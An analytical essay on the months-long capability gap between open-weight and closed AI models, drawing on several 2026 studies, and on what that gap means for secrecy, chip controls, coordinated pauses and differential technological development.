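Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a regular measure of how fast AI capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open model's score on a broad index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

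Epoch AI averages the gap over many days, so the result depends less on the date of the latest release. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. By this measure, open models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. The gap was six months if open models had to score strictly higher than the closed model to count as having caught up.

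Other studies cover narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government institute's study of models' skill at hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes another study of these skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

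| Source | What it compares | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Broad index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Broad index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Semafor | Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
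| Raschka | Broad index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

The gap has shown no clear trend since 2024. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but Epoch AI's later work used a different method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

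If progress speeds up, a gap that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in ability. The average gap on Epoch AI's index rose from about 7 points to 8, though the uncertainty is large enough that the rise may be noise. Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up, since the length of task they can do doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would match closed ones in about eleven months.

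A leader can also be far ahead of other closed developers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of how many issues each model could find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, and the best open model found 51.5%. Six open models together found fewer distinct issues than GPT-6 Astra did alone. But three other closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, found only 52–54%, barely more than the best open one, so most of the gap between closed and open models on this task was GPT-6 Astra's lead over all the other models.

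### Why future leads could be longer

Competitors can learn a leader's methods without gaining its computing power. Epoch AI's data suggest that open developers have caught up despite having far less of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index in January 2026, after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 after training with about eleven times as many operations, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. A follower can evidently come close to an older model with much less computing power. But if the leader uses the same methods on ten times as many chips, it can train a larger model or run ten times as many automated researchers.

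Chips are much harder to copy than methods. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed the company to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks replicating ASML's technology might take well over a decade.

Published scores can also make the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, a delay of almost four months, which is as long as the average gap between closed and open models. Open developers also test models privately before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays adds to the gap. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers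 work harder to raise their scores on public ones.

Past gaps may be an even poorer guide to future leads if automated researchers find methods that people would not have found for decades. The gaps measured so far come mostly from a period when people made the discoveries and often published them or took them to another company. If one company's AI found such methods and the company kept them secret, rivals could not count on catching up in a few months. Hiring away an employee would help less if no employee fully understood the methods, though stealing the company's files would still work.

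But rivals will have automated researchers too, and these might find in a few years what would have taken people fifty. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which came within hours of each other, suggest that every company with a good enough model can soon make a discovery that would have taken people much longer. How long a lead lasts would then depend largely on how long rivals take to build comparable automated researchers and get the chips to run them.

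A short lead could matter more during a takeoff. If AI progressed ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would be ahead by as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

### Secrecy, publication and pauses

Secrecy can prevent copying but not independent discovery. It therefore works best for discoveries that rivals are far from making, as IBM's long lead in differential cryptanalysis suggests. But it also deprives the developer of outside criticism and keeps other researchers from building on the work. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that US secrecy orders on patents appear to have kept inventions from the public, and that they reduced later work on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders.

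Controlling materials can work when secrecy fails. Sandberg observes that governments couldn't keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict access to raw materials and key components. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because people could easily move algorithms and code across borders. AI training methods can spread in the same way, but advanced chips are more like nuclear materials in that governments can restrict access to them.

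A developer can publish a secret later, but can't take back something it has published. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that websites can remove a model's weights, which makes them harder to find, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. That gives a developer a good reason to wait if it is unsure whether a discovery is dangerous. Waiting gains little if rivals are about to publish the same thing. But if nobody else would have found it for twenty years, publication could bring the danger twenty years closer.

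A developer's lead also limits how long it can pause alone. A company that is three months ahead of its closest rival can stop for about three months before the rival catches up. The rival would then overtake it if it had been making its own discoveries, but would slow down if it had been copying the leader's. If several leading companies paused together, they could wait longer, because their closest remaining rival would be further behind.

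Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can set and enforce the rules. Training the most advanced AI models requires large data centres, so a pause on very large training runs is more feasible than a ban on methods that developers have already published. But many companies and governments want these models, and no single authority controls them all.

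### Changing the order of discoveries

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. This technological completion conjecture is a strong version of the idea that technologies come sooner or later. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

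Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Sandberg adds that the conjecture can't be strictly true of every possible machine, since any civilisation has finite resources and time, but regards this as beside the point.

The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, so a contingentist could accept it. Two civilisations might cure the same disease using quite different biological theories. The conjecture also leaves open when technologies arrive and in what order. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 people had built most of it. Sandberg thinks nineteenth-century engineers could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

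Bostrom introduced *differential technological development* in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. It only requires changing which technology comes first, not preventing one forever. That is possible when neither technology is a prerequisite of the other. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented many of the epidemics that killed people in the Americas after Europeans arrived.

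Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, with a 5% chance of disaster in each year between. The total chance of disaster is almost 10%. If people delay the dangerous technology by a year and bring the defence forward by a year, both still arrive, but they arrive together in year eleven and that risk disappears.

It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen's examples include a missile shield, which defends a country but may also make it more willing to attack first. AI is also hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could reduce other risks, including those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, but thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential.

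Another objection is that delay hands the discovery to someone else. *Differential technological development* quotes a version of this argument from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which cutting funds will not stop progress or prevent its dangers. The objection is strongest when a discovery is ripe and the next developer is less careful. If a cautious company holds back and a reckless one is three months behind, the discovery comes three months later, but the reckless company makes it first. The objection is much weaker for distant discoveries, because it may be years before anyone else makes them. Believing the argument can also make it true. If five companies each go ahead because they expect the other four to, all five will race, even if each would rather wait.

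Delaying a discovery can be useful even when somebody else eventually makes it. Nielsen compares an imperfect ban to the locks on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still useful. In cybersecurity, the gap of six or seven months between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download an equally capable open model. Some attackers will get past the safeguards on closed models sooner, and some software makers won't fix their flaws, but a few months can be enough for those who do.
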